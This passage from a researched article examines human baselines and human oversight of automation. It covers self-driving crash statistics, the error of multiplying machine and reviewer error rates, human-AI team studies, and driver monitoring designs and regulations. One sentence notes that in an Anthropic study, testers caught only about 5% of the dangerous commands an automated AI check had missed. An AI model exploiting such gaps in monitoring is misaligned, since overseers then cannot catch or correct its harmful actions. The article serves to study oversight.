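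Many people have ignored the warning. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) reports that Elaine Chao, then the US transportation secretary, cited the figure on television in 2018. A Maine resident cited it to state legislators to argue that vehicle safety inspections do not make roads safer, but the survey behind the figure did not include detailed inspections, so it can't show that. TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that in January 2022, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the statistic misleading and said the Transportation Department should stop using it.

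A British government press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), similarly suggests that technology "could cut out human error altogether" and that drivers contribute to 88% of reported collisions. "Contribute to" is more accurate than "cause", because several things can contribute to one collision. But the figure doesn't show that removing the driver would prevent 88% of collisions.

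IIHS used the same American survey to estimate how many crashes automation would prevent if it removed only some kinds of driver error. For IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), researchers imagined that every car on the road drove itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but took the same risks as people. They assumed that these cars would avoid two groups of crashes:

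- those due only to a failure to see or recognise a hazard, which made up 23% of the total;
- those in which a driver was incapacitated by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep, which made up 10%.

The other two-thirds of the crashes might still happen, because they involved errors such as misjudging a gap, driving too fast for the conditions or swerving badly. Speeding, illegal manoeuvres and other planning errors contributed to about 40% of all the crashes.

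Automated cars could prevent more than a third of crashes, because designers can make them drive more cautiously than people do. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes suggests that its cars avoid other errors besides failures of perception. The IIHS method also leaves out crashes in which a driver was both speeding and looking away, although some of those drivers might have stopped in time if they had been watching the road.

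### Which human should the machine beat?

An average crash rate combines careful drivers with drunk, tired and distracted ones. Of the 35,092 people who died on US roads in 2015, 10,265 died in crashes that involved alcohol-impaired driving, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts* (2020). If impaired drivers cover 2% of all miles and account for all of those deaths, everyone else has a death rate about 72% of the average (0.7075 ÷ 0.98). A car that is 20% safer than the average driver would then be about 11% more dangerous than unimpaired drivers.

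Fatigue is harder to separate out. In the survey that produced the 94% figure, investigators judged that 7% of drivers were fatigued and 68% were not, with the remaining quarter unknown, according to NHTSA.

#### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo also compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses the model to test responses to other road users' surprising actions. No real driver performs at this level all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away. The model also has an advantage because Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best result, whereas a person has to choose one without knowing how it will end.

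In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested Waymo's software and a model driver on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulated conflicts that another road user started, the software prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver. Sixteen conflicts are too few to measure the difference precisely, and Waymo supplied the software, the model and the simulation. The test also covers only the response to a danger. The model driver starts from the same speed and position as Waymo's car, so it benefits from any caution the software showed beforehand.

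Still, the model's results suggest that much of the benefit in these conflicts comes from being sober and watching the road. Comparing the machine with the average driver obscures this, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

#### The "competent and careful" driver

UN rules require automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to "careful and competent" drivers. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that this is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be impaired or distracted. It proposes judging cars by behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions.

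Neither set of rules expresses this as a crash rate. Draft UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and does not favour any one approach. Two companies could therefore meet the standard by comparing their cars with quite different imaginary drivers. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

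An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, includes two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested them on 38 real near-crashes in which a slower car suddenly moved into the driver's lane.

The first model simulates a driver who notices the other car once it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and crashed in three cases that they had survived. The second model is designed to brake gently and early, in proportion to the threat. It generally braked much earlier than the real drivers, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. An automated car that looks safe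 compared with the first model could therefore look dangerous compared with the second.

The test favoured the real drivers, since all 38 had avoided a crash and none were distracted. But crashes were rare even before this selection. Only three of the 685 similar events from which the cases were drawn were crashes. At that rate, we would expect about 0.2 crashes in 38 events, but the first model had three.

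### Hazards that never become crashes

In the other 682 events, nobody crashed. A crash database would leave them out, just as crash reports leave out many of the crashes a backup operator prevents. If designers remove the driver, they also remove the skill that kept those events from becoming crashes.

Suppose drivers face 1,000 hazards, resolve 995 and crash in five, and investigators attribute all five crashes to human error. If a machine avoids those five crashes but fails to resolve 1% of the other 995 hazards, it will have about 10 crashes, twice as many as the drivers had.

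People also create many of these hazards. In each of the 685 events, another driver had moved across at a bad moment, and an automated car might not have done so. A fair comparison has to count both the hazards each kind of driver creates and the share each resolves.

### Errors that automation adds

A machine can avoid every typical human mistake and still make others. A person who can't tell whether a shape ahead is a bicycle or a car can still see it crossing the road. In the Tempe crash, however, Uber's software discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement each time it reclassified her. The engineers would not have learned of this fault from any survey of human error, because human drivers don't make that mistake.

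A software fault can also affect every car that runs the same version. Suppose a city has 1,000 human drivers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on a given day. On average one of them crashes each day, and the chance of ten or more crashing on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. If the city instead had 1,000 identical driverless cars that never crashed, except that on one day in 1,000 some unusual condition made all of them fail, the average would still be one crash a day, but the city could expect a day with 1,000 crashes about every three years. Hospitals and rescue services could cope with a few crashes each day much more easily than with 1,000 on one day.

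Real faults are less uniform because cars don't all meet the same condition at once. Companies can also withdraw or repair a whole fleet, as Waymo did when it paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction sites. One correction can prevent the same error in thousands of cars, whereas human drivers have to learn separately. But a company that compares only average crash rates will overlook the danger of many cars failing at the same time.

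### Doing the work and checking it

A person's error rate also depends on the task. Engineers assessing nuclear plants use human reliability analysis, which estimates the chance of error for each task and adjusts it for conditions such as stress and time pressure.

In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published an influential version of this method in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They estimated that an operator who follows a long checklist and ticks off each step has about a 0.3% chance of skipping any given step. They also estimated that a person who routinely checks someone else's work against written instructions has about a 10% chance of missing an error. That is more than 30 times the first figure, although the same person might do both jobs.

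HEART, a British method from the 1980s, starts with a basic error rate for the type of task. An analyst can multiply that rate by up to 17 if the situation is unfamiliar, and by up to 11 if there is too little time to detect and correct a mistake. A backup operator who has to take over from a failing machine may face both conditions, which together could multiply a small basic rate by as much as 187. These numbers rely heavily on expert judgement, so they are better for identifying dangerous conditions than for predicting an exact error rate.

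In the NHS experiment with AI prompts, readers' median miss rate on cancers that the AI had failed to mark was about twice as high with the AI as without it. Their error rate without the AI was therefore a poor guide to how well they would catch its omissions.

### The multiplication mistake

A designer may assume that adding a reviewer multiplies a machine's reliability. Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, and a person who does the same work alone errs once in 100. The product is 1 in 100,000, which seems very safe. But if the person catches only 20% of the machine's errors, 80% of them get through:

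- the mistaken calculation is 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000;
- the correct calculation is 1/1,000 × 0.8 = 8 in 10,000.

The true figure is 80 times higher than the product, and only a fifth lower than the machine's own failure rate. The general formula is:

P(error gets through) = P(machine errs) × P(person misses the error | machine errs)

The vertical bar means "given that", and the last term is a conditional probability, equal to 1 minus the catch rate. The designer instead used the person's error rate when she works alone. That would be correct only if she were as reliable at checking as at doing the work, and if the cases the machine gets wrong were no harder for her than the rest.

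Even if the person never sees the machine's answer, multiplying their error rates can underestimate how often both are wrong, because both may err more on hard cases. Suppose each case needs a yes or no, and 1% of cases are hard. The machine errs on 10% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, or 1 case in 1,000 overall. The person errs on half of the hard cases and about 0.5% of the easy ones, or about 1 in 100 overall. Multiplying these overall rates gives 1 in 100,000, but both are wrong in 1% × 10% × 50% of cases, or 5 in 10,000. That is 50 times as many, without any complacency or automation bias.

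Swain and Guttmann's handbook includes a correction for related failures. The analyst judges how strongly a second failure depends on the first, then uses one of five formulas, in which N is the chance of the second failure on its own. They devised the formulas for human tasks, but the table applies them to the machine and the person in the example, with N = 0.01 and 1,000 machine errors per million cases.

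| Dependence | Chance that the person also fails | Result | Errors that get through per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 6% | 60 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 15% | 151 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | 505 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

Even at low dependence, six times as many errors get through as multiplying the error rates would predict. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors lets 800 out of 1,000 through, which is between high and complete dependence.

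A human reviewer may also add errors. If a machine makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases and the reviewer catches two of them, she only has to wrongly overturn three of the 9,990 correct outputs for the final results to contain more errors than the machine made alone. She might still be worth employing if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she adds.

The same formula applies when a second AI system checks the first. Two copies of one model are likely to share many weaknesses, and different models may share some if they learned from much of the same material. People and machines can share weaknesses too. In Anthropic's study, testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed.

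### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

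People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

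Vaccaro and her co-authors suggested that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored about 88% on the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95% on the birds. People working with the AI fell 19 points short of this on the reviews and 5 points short on the birds.

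Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier work. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

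Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and other features of those experiments may explain it. The earlier analysis found just three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit.

The AI agents may also have misread some studies. The researchers checked small samples themselves and had an agent from another model family check more. They caution that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement between the agents does not prove that either is right.

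Both analyses measure average performance, so neither shows that an organisation should remove its reviewers. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent a rare disaster. But an organisation can't assume that adding a person to a better machine will improve the results, so it needs to test the person alone, the machine alone and the two together.

### What a human baseline is good for

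Comparing a machine with people can help decide whether to deploy it at all, since waiting for a near-perfect one can lead to avoidable deaths. The British government considers zero collisions unrealistic. British law is meant to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and to make roads safer with the cars than without them.

The second aim depends on whom the machine replaces. In the earlier example, impaired drivers cover 2% of miles and have a death rate almost 15 times the average. A driverless taxi as safe as the average driver would cut the risk on a trip by about 93% if it replaced an impaired driver, but raise it by about 39% if it replaced an unimpaired one.

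A good average can also hide poor performance in particular situations. A self-driving car might crash less often than human drivers overall but hit more cyclists. Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo therefore sets minimum standards for each group of scenarios as well as looking at overall performance.

Once a company has decided to deploy a machine, the human error rate gives its designers little help in dividing the work between the machine and people. Suppose a self-driving car crashes half as often as the people it would replace. That may be a good reason to let it drive, but it doesn't show whether adding a backup operator would make it safer. To find out, the company needs to know which errors the car still makes and how many of them the operator would catch in time.

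## Which interfaces keep a backup operator alert?

A backup operator has little reason to stay alert when the machine seldom fails, so designers try to build interfaces that keep her alert. Some check whether she is watching, some hand part of the work back to her, and some show her when the machine is having trouble. The best test would be to count how many failures operators catch with and without the interface, but most tests of car interfaces measure something easier, such as where drivers look.

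### Hands and eyes

The simplest driver monitor is a torque sensor, which detects the small turning force of a person's hands on the steering wheel. If it detects no force for a while, the car shows a message, then adds sounds and more urgent warnings. If the driver still doesn't respond, some cars slow to a stop and lock her out of the automation for the rest of the trip. The lockout protects other people from a driver who won't respond, and gives her a reason to respond sooner.

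A torque sensor accepts a driver who is reading her phone with one hand hanging from the wheel, but may reject one who is watching the road with a light grip. Tesla drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained that the car's hands-on-wheel alerts came on when their hands were already there.

A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes measures something closer to attention, and it also works in cars that allow hands-free driving. But it can't always detect what the driver is looking at, as the Ford crash in Philadelphia showed. BMW told Quartz that its tests found no clear advantage in turning on the camera in one of its hands-on systems, though the company was defending a poor rating at the time.

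### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers soon learn what a monitor will accept. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only with a torque sensor.

Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half the time, they already had at least one hand on the wheel. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

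Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%. A reminder was therefore about 71% less likely to escalate (1 − 0.36/1.26). Around the time of each warning, drivers were looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often than before. Counting only escalations would have made them seem more attentive, because they had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to touch the wheel.

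The lockout may still have worked as a deterrent, since 10 of the 14 drivers were never locked out. The study had so few drivers, and no group using a different monitor, that it can't show whether the drivers would have been more or less distracted without the reminders.

A companion study followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving manually. Volvo updated the steering and then the attention reminders during the three years of data collection, so the researchers compared three groups of drivers. The group with the newest reminders was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. But the researchers had recruited frequent highway drivers for that group, so the high figure doesn't show that the update increased distraction.

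### The IIHS safeguard ratings

In March 2024, IIHS published ratings of the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). To earn full marks for its alerts and emergency procedures, a system has to respond on this schedule when a driver disengages:

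- within 10 seconds, alert her in two ways, such as a sound and a message;
- before 20 seconds, add a third kind of alert or begin to slow the car;
- within 35 seconds, begin to slow the car if it hasn't already, then call for help and prevent her from restarting the automation on that drive.

At 70 mph, a car covers about two-thirds of a mile in 35 seconds. The schedule can stop a driver who has fallen asleep on an empty road, but it does little for someone who looks down for four seconds just before the traffic stops.

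Engineers tested the monitors by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face, looking down, taking their hands off the wheel and, in hands-free systems, holding a foam block the size of a phone. No system passed every test. The table shows results for five systems from the full IIHS ratings.

| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
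| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot (before the 2023 recall) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |

The overall rating also covers other features, such as whether the driver can switch off automatic emergency braking. This is partly why BlueCruise did badly overall, even though no system rated higher for monitoring or reminders. Yet BlueCruise was in use in both fatal Ford crashes of early 2024. In San Antonio, the driver kept glancing briefly at the road, which restarted the timer, whereas the IIHS test driver looked away continuously. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone, and BlueCruise had failed to detect the foam block.

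The two BlueCruise crashes show that a system can earn a good rating for its reminders and still miss a common kind of distraction. Two crashes are too few to show whether BlueCruise was better or worse than its competitors, and nobody has yet shown that cars with better safeguard ratings crash less.

### Looking without expecting to act

Even a perfect gaze tracker would miss some drivers who are about to crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers on a track in Sweden. Each supervised a Volvo that drove itself almost perfectly, following another car at about 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

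The first 30 drivers had only general instructions and no reminders. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The researchers had the car brake automatically for this group.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the object themselves. They received warnings if they looked away too much. These worked well, and none of the first 16 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds. But 21 of the 76 (28%, 95% confidence interval 19–39%) still hit the object.

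Telling drivers about the car's limits made little difference. In one experiment, drivers read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility, and 5 of 16 (31%) crashed. In the next, drivers had half an hour of classroom training, including a video of a car that failed to detect an obstacle, and 16 of 60 (27%) crashed. Reminding drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't clearly help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who received reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not.

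Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of about 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others. Several said they had seen the object but assumed the car would deal with it, and realised too late that it wouldn't. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed 76 drivers in the same set-up and found that only those with high trust crashed.

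Victor and colleagues concluded that a driver has to understand that she needs to act, as well as see the danger. Watching the road seems to have been useful but not sufficient. In the classroom-trained group, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with about 3 of the 44 who didn't crash.

The drivers were all Volvo employees, and a backup safety driver was in the car. Some drivers said they had assumed hitting the object would be harmless, so the crash rate on a public road might be lower. The experiments also had no manual-driving group, so they can't show how many drivers without automation would have hit an object that appeared three seconds ahead, though those drivers would have known that braking was their job.

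Written warnings failed in a simulator too. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports that when a car braked for no reason, 25 of 32 drivers did not press the accelerator to override it. The study had given 16 of the 32 drivers information like that in a car manual, so at least nine of those 16 did not override the car.

### Giving some of the work back

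A driver who steers for part of the trip can't assume that the car is handling everything. Parasuraman and colleagues' 1996 experiment on returning tasks to the operator used the same kind of flight simulation as their earlier work on complacency, with automation monitoring the engine gauges. Each participant completed three 30-minute sessions.

All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then took over the engine gauges for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In a second group, only the participants who had been monitoring poorly took over. The control groups kept the automation throughout. After the automation resumed, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures than before.

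The manual spell may have worked because it made participants look at the gauges regularly and so restored the habit. It may also have helped that they dealt with every malfunction themselves, which gave them recent practice at recognising one. The result suggests that an organisation could schedule short manual spells without first measuring each person's attention.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists several studies that found benefits from adaptive automation, which shifts work between the person and the machine as conditions change. It argues that too little work can be as dangerous as too much, because attention slips in both cases. In a car, though, each handover adds a moment when the driver may be unsure whether the car is steering itself. Some Autopilot crashes happened within seconds after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering.

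#### Shared steering

Shared, or cooperative, steering lets the driver adjust the car's position in the lane while the automation stays on, which avoids the handover. This could help because people's eyes guide their hands when they steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that automated steering breaks this link, and cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less steadily afterwards.

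Drivers who have their hands off the wheel are also slower to take over. In the simulator study of 32 drivers, none of them kept the car out of the oncoming lane when the steering automation reached its limit in a bend. Their steering reaction times were between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, partly because they had to grasp the wheel first.

*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Ford and Nissan systems allow shared steering, while GM and Tesla systems stop steering when the driver turns the wheel. Owners watched a video of their car passing a truck whose trailer was weaving. The share who expected to leave their hands off the wheel was 48% lower among owners with shared steering.

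Each group included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so that difference can't easily explain the result. Most owners thought their own car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so the design may influence people without their noticing. But the survey recorded only what people said they would do, and Ford and Nissan owners may differ from GM and Tesla owners in other ways.

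#### Making the machine the backup

In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) made the automation the backup in one condition of a simulator study with 31 people. The person steered, and the automation took over only when an eye tracker showed that she was looking away. This design avoids asking a person to monitor a machine for hours. Automatic emergency braking divides the work similarly. However, a driver might look away more often once she learns that the car will take over when she does.

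### Planted targets

Operators who only watch still need some reason to expect a failure. Threat image projection gives airport screeners one by adding a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, she sees a message that it was fictional, and if she lets the bag through, she is shown what she missed. This gives her regular practice and feedback, and lets her employer estimate how often she catches threats.

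Signal detection theory shows why planting even a few threats could matter. Suppose a screener can distinguish threats from harmless bags moderately well (d′ = 2) and treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If one bag in a million contains a real threat, her best criterion is:

- c = 1 + ln(1,000,000 ÷ 20)/2 ≈ 6.4, at which she catches practically no threats.

If the software adds a fictional threat to one bag in 50 and she can't tell the two kinds apart, it becomes:

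- c = 1 + ln(49 ÷ 20)/2 ≈ 1.45, at which she catches about 71% of threats, real or fictional, and flags about 7% of harmless bags.

The planted images change what the screener should expect to see, so she needs less evidence to stop a bag. As a result, she also searches more innocent people's luggage.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for rare targets without feedback, but added short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. These bursts helped them keep a suitable criterion when targets became rare again, which several other methods had failed to do. Feedback also seemed to help in Mackworth's clock test, where detection hardly fell among participants who received it on every signal.

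Planted targets work only if they resemble real ones. If a screener sees the same library of images for years, or notices the odd edges the software leaves around them, she may learn to spot the planted threats without getting better at finding real ones. Her measured catch rate would be too high. A precise estimate also requires many planted images. Even with 300 of them and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way.

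Designers can easily plant a false reading in a control room's display if the system removes it as soon as the operator responds, but a carmaker can't safely plant a steering fault on a public road. It could test drivers' responses in a simulator, but a session every few months would not make a fault seem likely on an ordinary commute.

### Showing when the machine is unsure

An interface can also change a driver's expectations by showing her how well the automation is working. She can then relax somewhat on a clear road and prepare to take over when snow covers the lane markings.

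In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself in snow. They took over faster when needed than drivers without the display, although they had spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the automation less. The same year, Johannes Beller and colleagues found that when the automation failed, drivers who had seen a symbol when it was uncertain had more time left before a collision.

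Small gains in takeover time can matter. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues, the average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres in that time. A display that saves one second therefore saves about 31 metres, which could be enough to prevent a serious crash.

The displays take some attention themselves. In a 2019 simulator study, Alexander Kunze and colleagues showed drivers an animated heartbeat that changed with the system's uncertainty, along with a number. Drivers took over more safely with the display, but they reported a higher workload and did worse at their other tasks.

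A more basic problem is that the display can warn the driver only if the car detects its own uncertainty. In simulator studies, researchers decide when the automation will fail, so they can make the display give a useful warning. A real car may misread a scene with high confidence and show the driver a reassuring signal just before it crashes. The display could then be worse than none, because the driver may have learned to rely on it.

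In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, starting 5.2 seconds before impact. A display could have sounded an alert when this happened, which might have made the operator look up in time to brake. But if the software often reclassified harmless objects too, the operator would have heard the same alert many times a day.

### Why false alarms weaken real ones

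When danger is rare, even an accurate alarm system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a car checks the road once a minute, and the driver needs to intervene in one minute out of every 10,000. In 100,000 minutes, there are 10 hazards and 99,990 safe minutes. A system that detects 99% of hazards and sounds an alarm in only 1% of safe minutes will produce about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are true.

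Engineers can make the alarm less sensitive, but then it misses more hazards. The table compares three possible settings.

| Hazards detected | False alarms per safe minute | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

People respond less often to alarms that are usually false. James Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995 that most participants in an experiment responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If a driver did this with the alarms in the table, she would act on 0.1 of the 10 hazards at the most sensitive setting (9.9 × 1%), 0.8 at the middle one and 3.6 at the least sensitive, which would prevent the most crashes despite detecting the fewest hazards.

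A driver who can check the road in half a second has less reason to ignore an alarm than a participant who can't check at all. Evidence from working professionals is also more encouraging. In a 2009 study of conflict alerts in US air traffic control, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found that 47% of the alerts were false, but they saw no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts responded less. Controllers were watching the aircraft anyway and had often acted before the alert. An operator who relies on the alarm to tell her when to look may react differently.

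False alarms also help explain the Tesla drivers' behavior. About half of their warnings came when they already had a hand on the wheel, so nudging the wheel was a sensible way to correct the sensor. But the same nudge also silenced justified warnings. A monitor with fewer false alarms would give drivers less practice at dismissing its warnings.

### Breaks, rotation and a second operator

Changes to the work schedule don't require sensors. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided most of the decline in detection. European airport security rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuously checking X-ray images of cabin baggage, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images.

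The ideal interval is uncertain. In 2020, Daniela Buser and colleagues reported that professional screeners who checked simulated cabin baggage for an hour maintained their detection performance, with or without breaks. Trained people who have to decide about every bag may resist the vigilance decrement better than Mackworth's participants, who waited for a pointer to jump. Watching an uneventful motorway as a driver is more like Mackworth's task.

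Rotating operators between monitoring and other work gives them a rest from watching without leaving them idle. If the other work is doing the machine's task by hand, rotation may also bring some of the benefits of returning control. But rest mainly helps people whose attention has faded. The Volvo employees who saw the object and waited for the car to brake had been driving for only half an hour, and more rest would not have made them realize that it was their job to act.

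Adding a second operator may not catch more failures, because each may check less if she expects the other to notice. Suppose an operator working alone catches 70% of failures, and two operators' misses are independent. If both keep that rate, together they will catch 91% (1 − 0.3²). If both rates fall to 45%, the pair will catch about 70% (1 − 0.55²), no more than one operator alone.

Experiments suggest this danger is real. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person student crews in a flight simulator were no better than individuals at avoiding errors due to automation bias. Dietlind Cymek reported in 2018 that people who shared responsibility for monitoring an automated system checked it less than those with sole responsibility.

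Giving two people different duties, as Uber did before it cut its crews to one person, might work better. Nobody has measured how many crashes this prevents, and it doubles staffing costs.

### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No 171*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), entered into force in September 2024. It covers "driver control assistance systems", its term for partial automation. A car must monitor the driver's hands and gaze, escalate its warnings if the driver seems disengaged, and stop if the driver does not respond. Manufacturers must also monitor how their systems perform after approval. The EU, Britain and Japan, among others, use the regulation, but the US does not.

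Regulators have been working on looser limits for driving automation and stricter ones for driver monitoring. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, including on motorways while her hands are off the wheel. ETSC, a European road safety group, calls the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the new features would make assistance too similar to automated driving. The working party sent the draft forward for a vote in June 2026. A separate proposal in April would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

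IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* found that drivers overwhelmingly preferred to start lane changes themselves and that most accepted several kinds of monitoring.

Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars for European buyers but can't ban a car. Its 2026 protocols award points for detecting distraction, drowsiness and unresponsive drivers. They count repeated short glances away, the kind BlueCruise missed in San Antonio, as distraction once they add up to about 10 seconds in any 30. A driver who looked away 80% of the time, as the San Antonio driver did in his last five seconds, would reach that total in about 12.5 seconds.

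China's industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory standard for combined driver assistance in September 2025 and planned to apply it from 2027. The draft required cars to check both the driver's hands and gaze, warn drivers who disengage, and temporarily block the system for those who do so repeatedly.

The US has no federal standard for how a partially automated car must monitor its driver. NHTSA can seek a recall when it finds a safety defect, as it did with Autopilot, and IIHS ratings put some pressure on manufacturers. Congress has required new cars to detect impaired drivers by 2027, but Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that the technology was not ready for cars sold to the public.

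All these requirements concern signs of attention, mainly the position of the hands, head and eyes. None requires a manufacturer to show that ordinary drivers will brake for a hazard that the automation ignores. Most of the drivers who hit the bag or the inflatable car in the Volvo experiments would probably have passed a check of their gaze and hands shortly before they crashed. As part of approval, a regulator could ask for a similar experiment with drivers who don't work for the manufacturer, and set a maximum crash rate. By the rule of three, about 60 drivers in a row would have to avoid the object for the regulator to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of drivers would crash.

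### Ranking the designs

The list below ranks designs by the strength of the evidence that each one helps people catch more of a machine's failures, strongest first. The ranking is a judgement, because few experiments have compared the designs directly.

| Rank | Design | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted targets with feedback | Controlled experiments found better detection | Hard to use in a moving car |
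| 2 | Breaks and shorter watches | Laboratory studies found better detection | Professionals may need breaks less often, and rest doesn't correct excessive trust |
| 3 | Temporary return of control | A controlled experiment found better detection afterwards | Simulated flight, with frequent failures |
| 4 | Uncertainty displays | Simulator trials found faster or safer takeovers | The machine must know when it is unsure |
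| 5 | Gaze cameras with escalating alerts | Track tests found that drivers looked at the road more | Many drivers still failed to act |
| 6 | Shared steering | Owners said they would be readier to steer | No measurements of actual driving |
| 7 | A second person with the same duty | Experiments found little or no benefit | Each may rely on the other |
| 8 | Torque sensors alone | Drivers responded quickly to warnings | Drivers learned to satisfy the sensor while distracted |

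Gaze cameras would rank first if the only goal were to keep a driver's eyes on the road. They are also more practical in a private car than planted faults or scheduled breaks, so a low rank is no reason to leave them out. A carmaker could combine them with shared steering and with emergency braking that works at every speed the automation allows, to give some protection when a driver looks but does not act.

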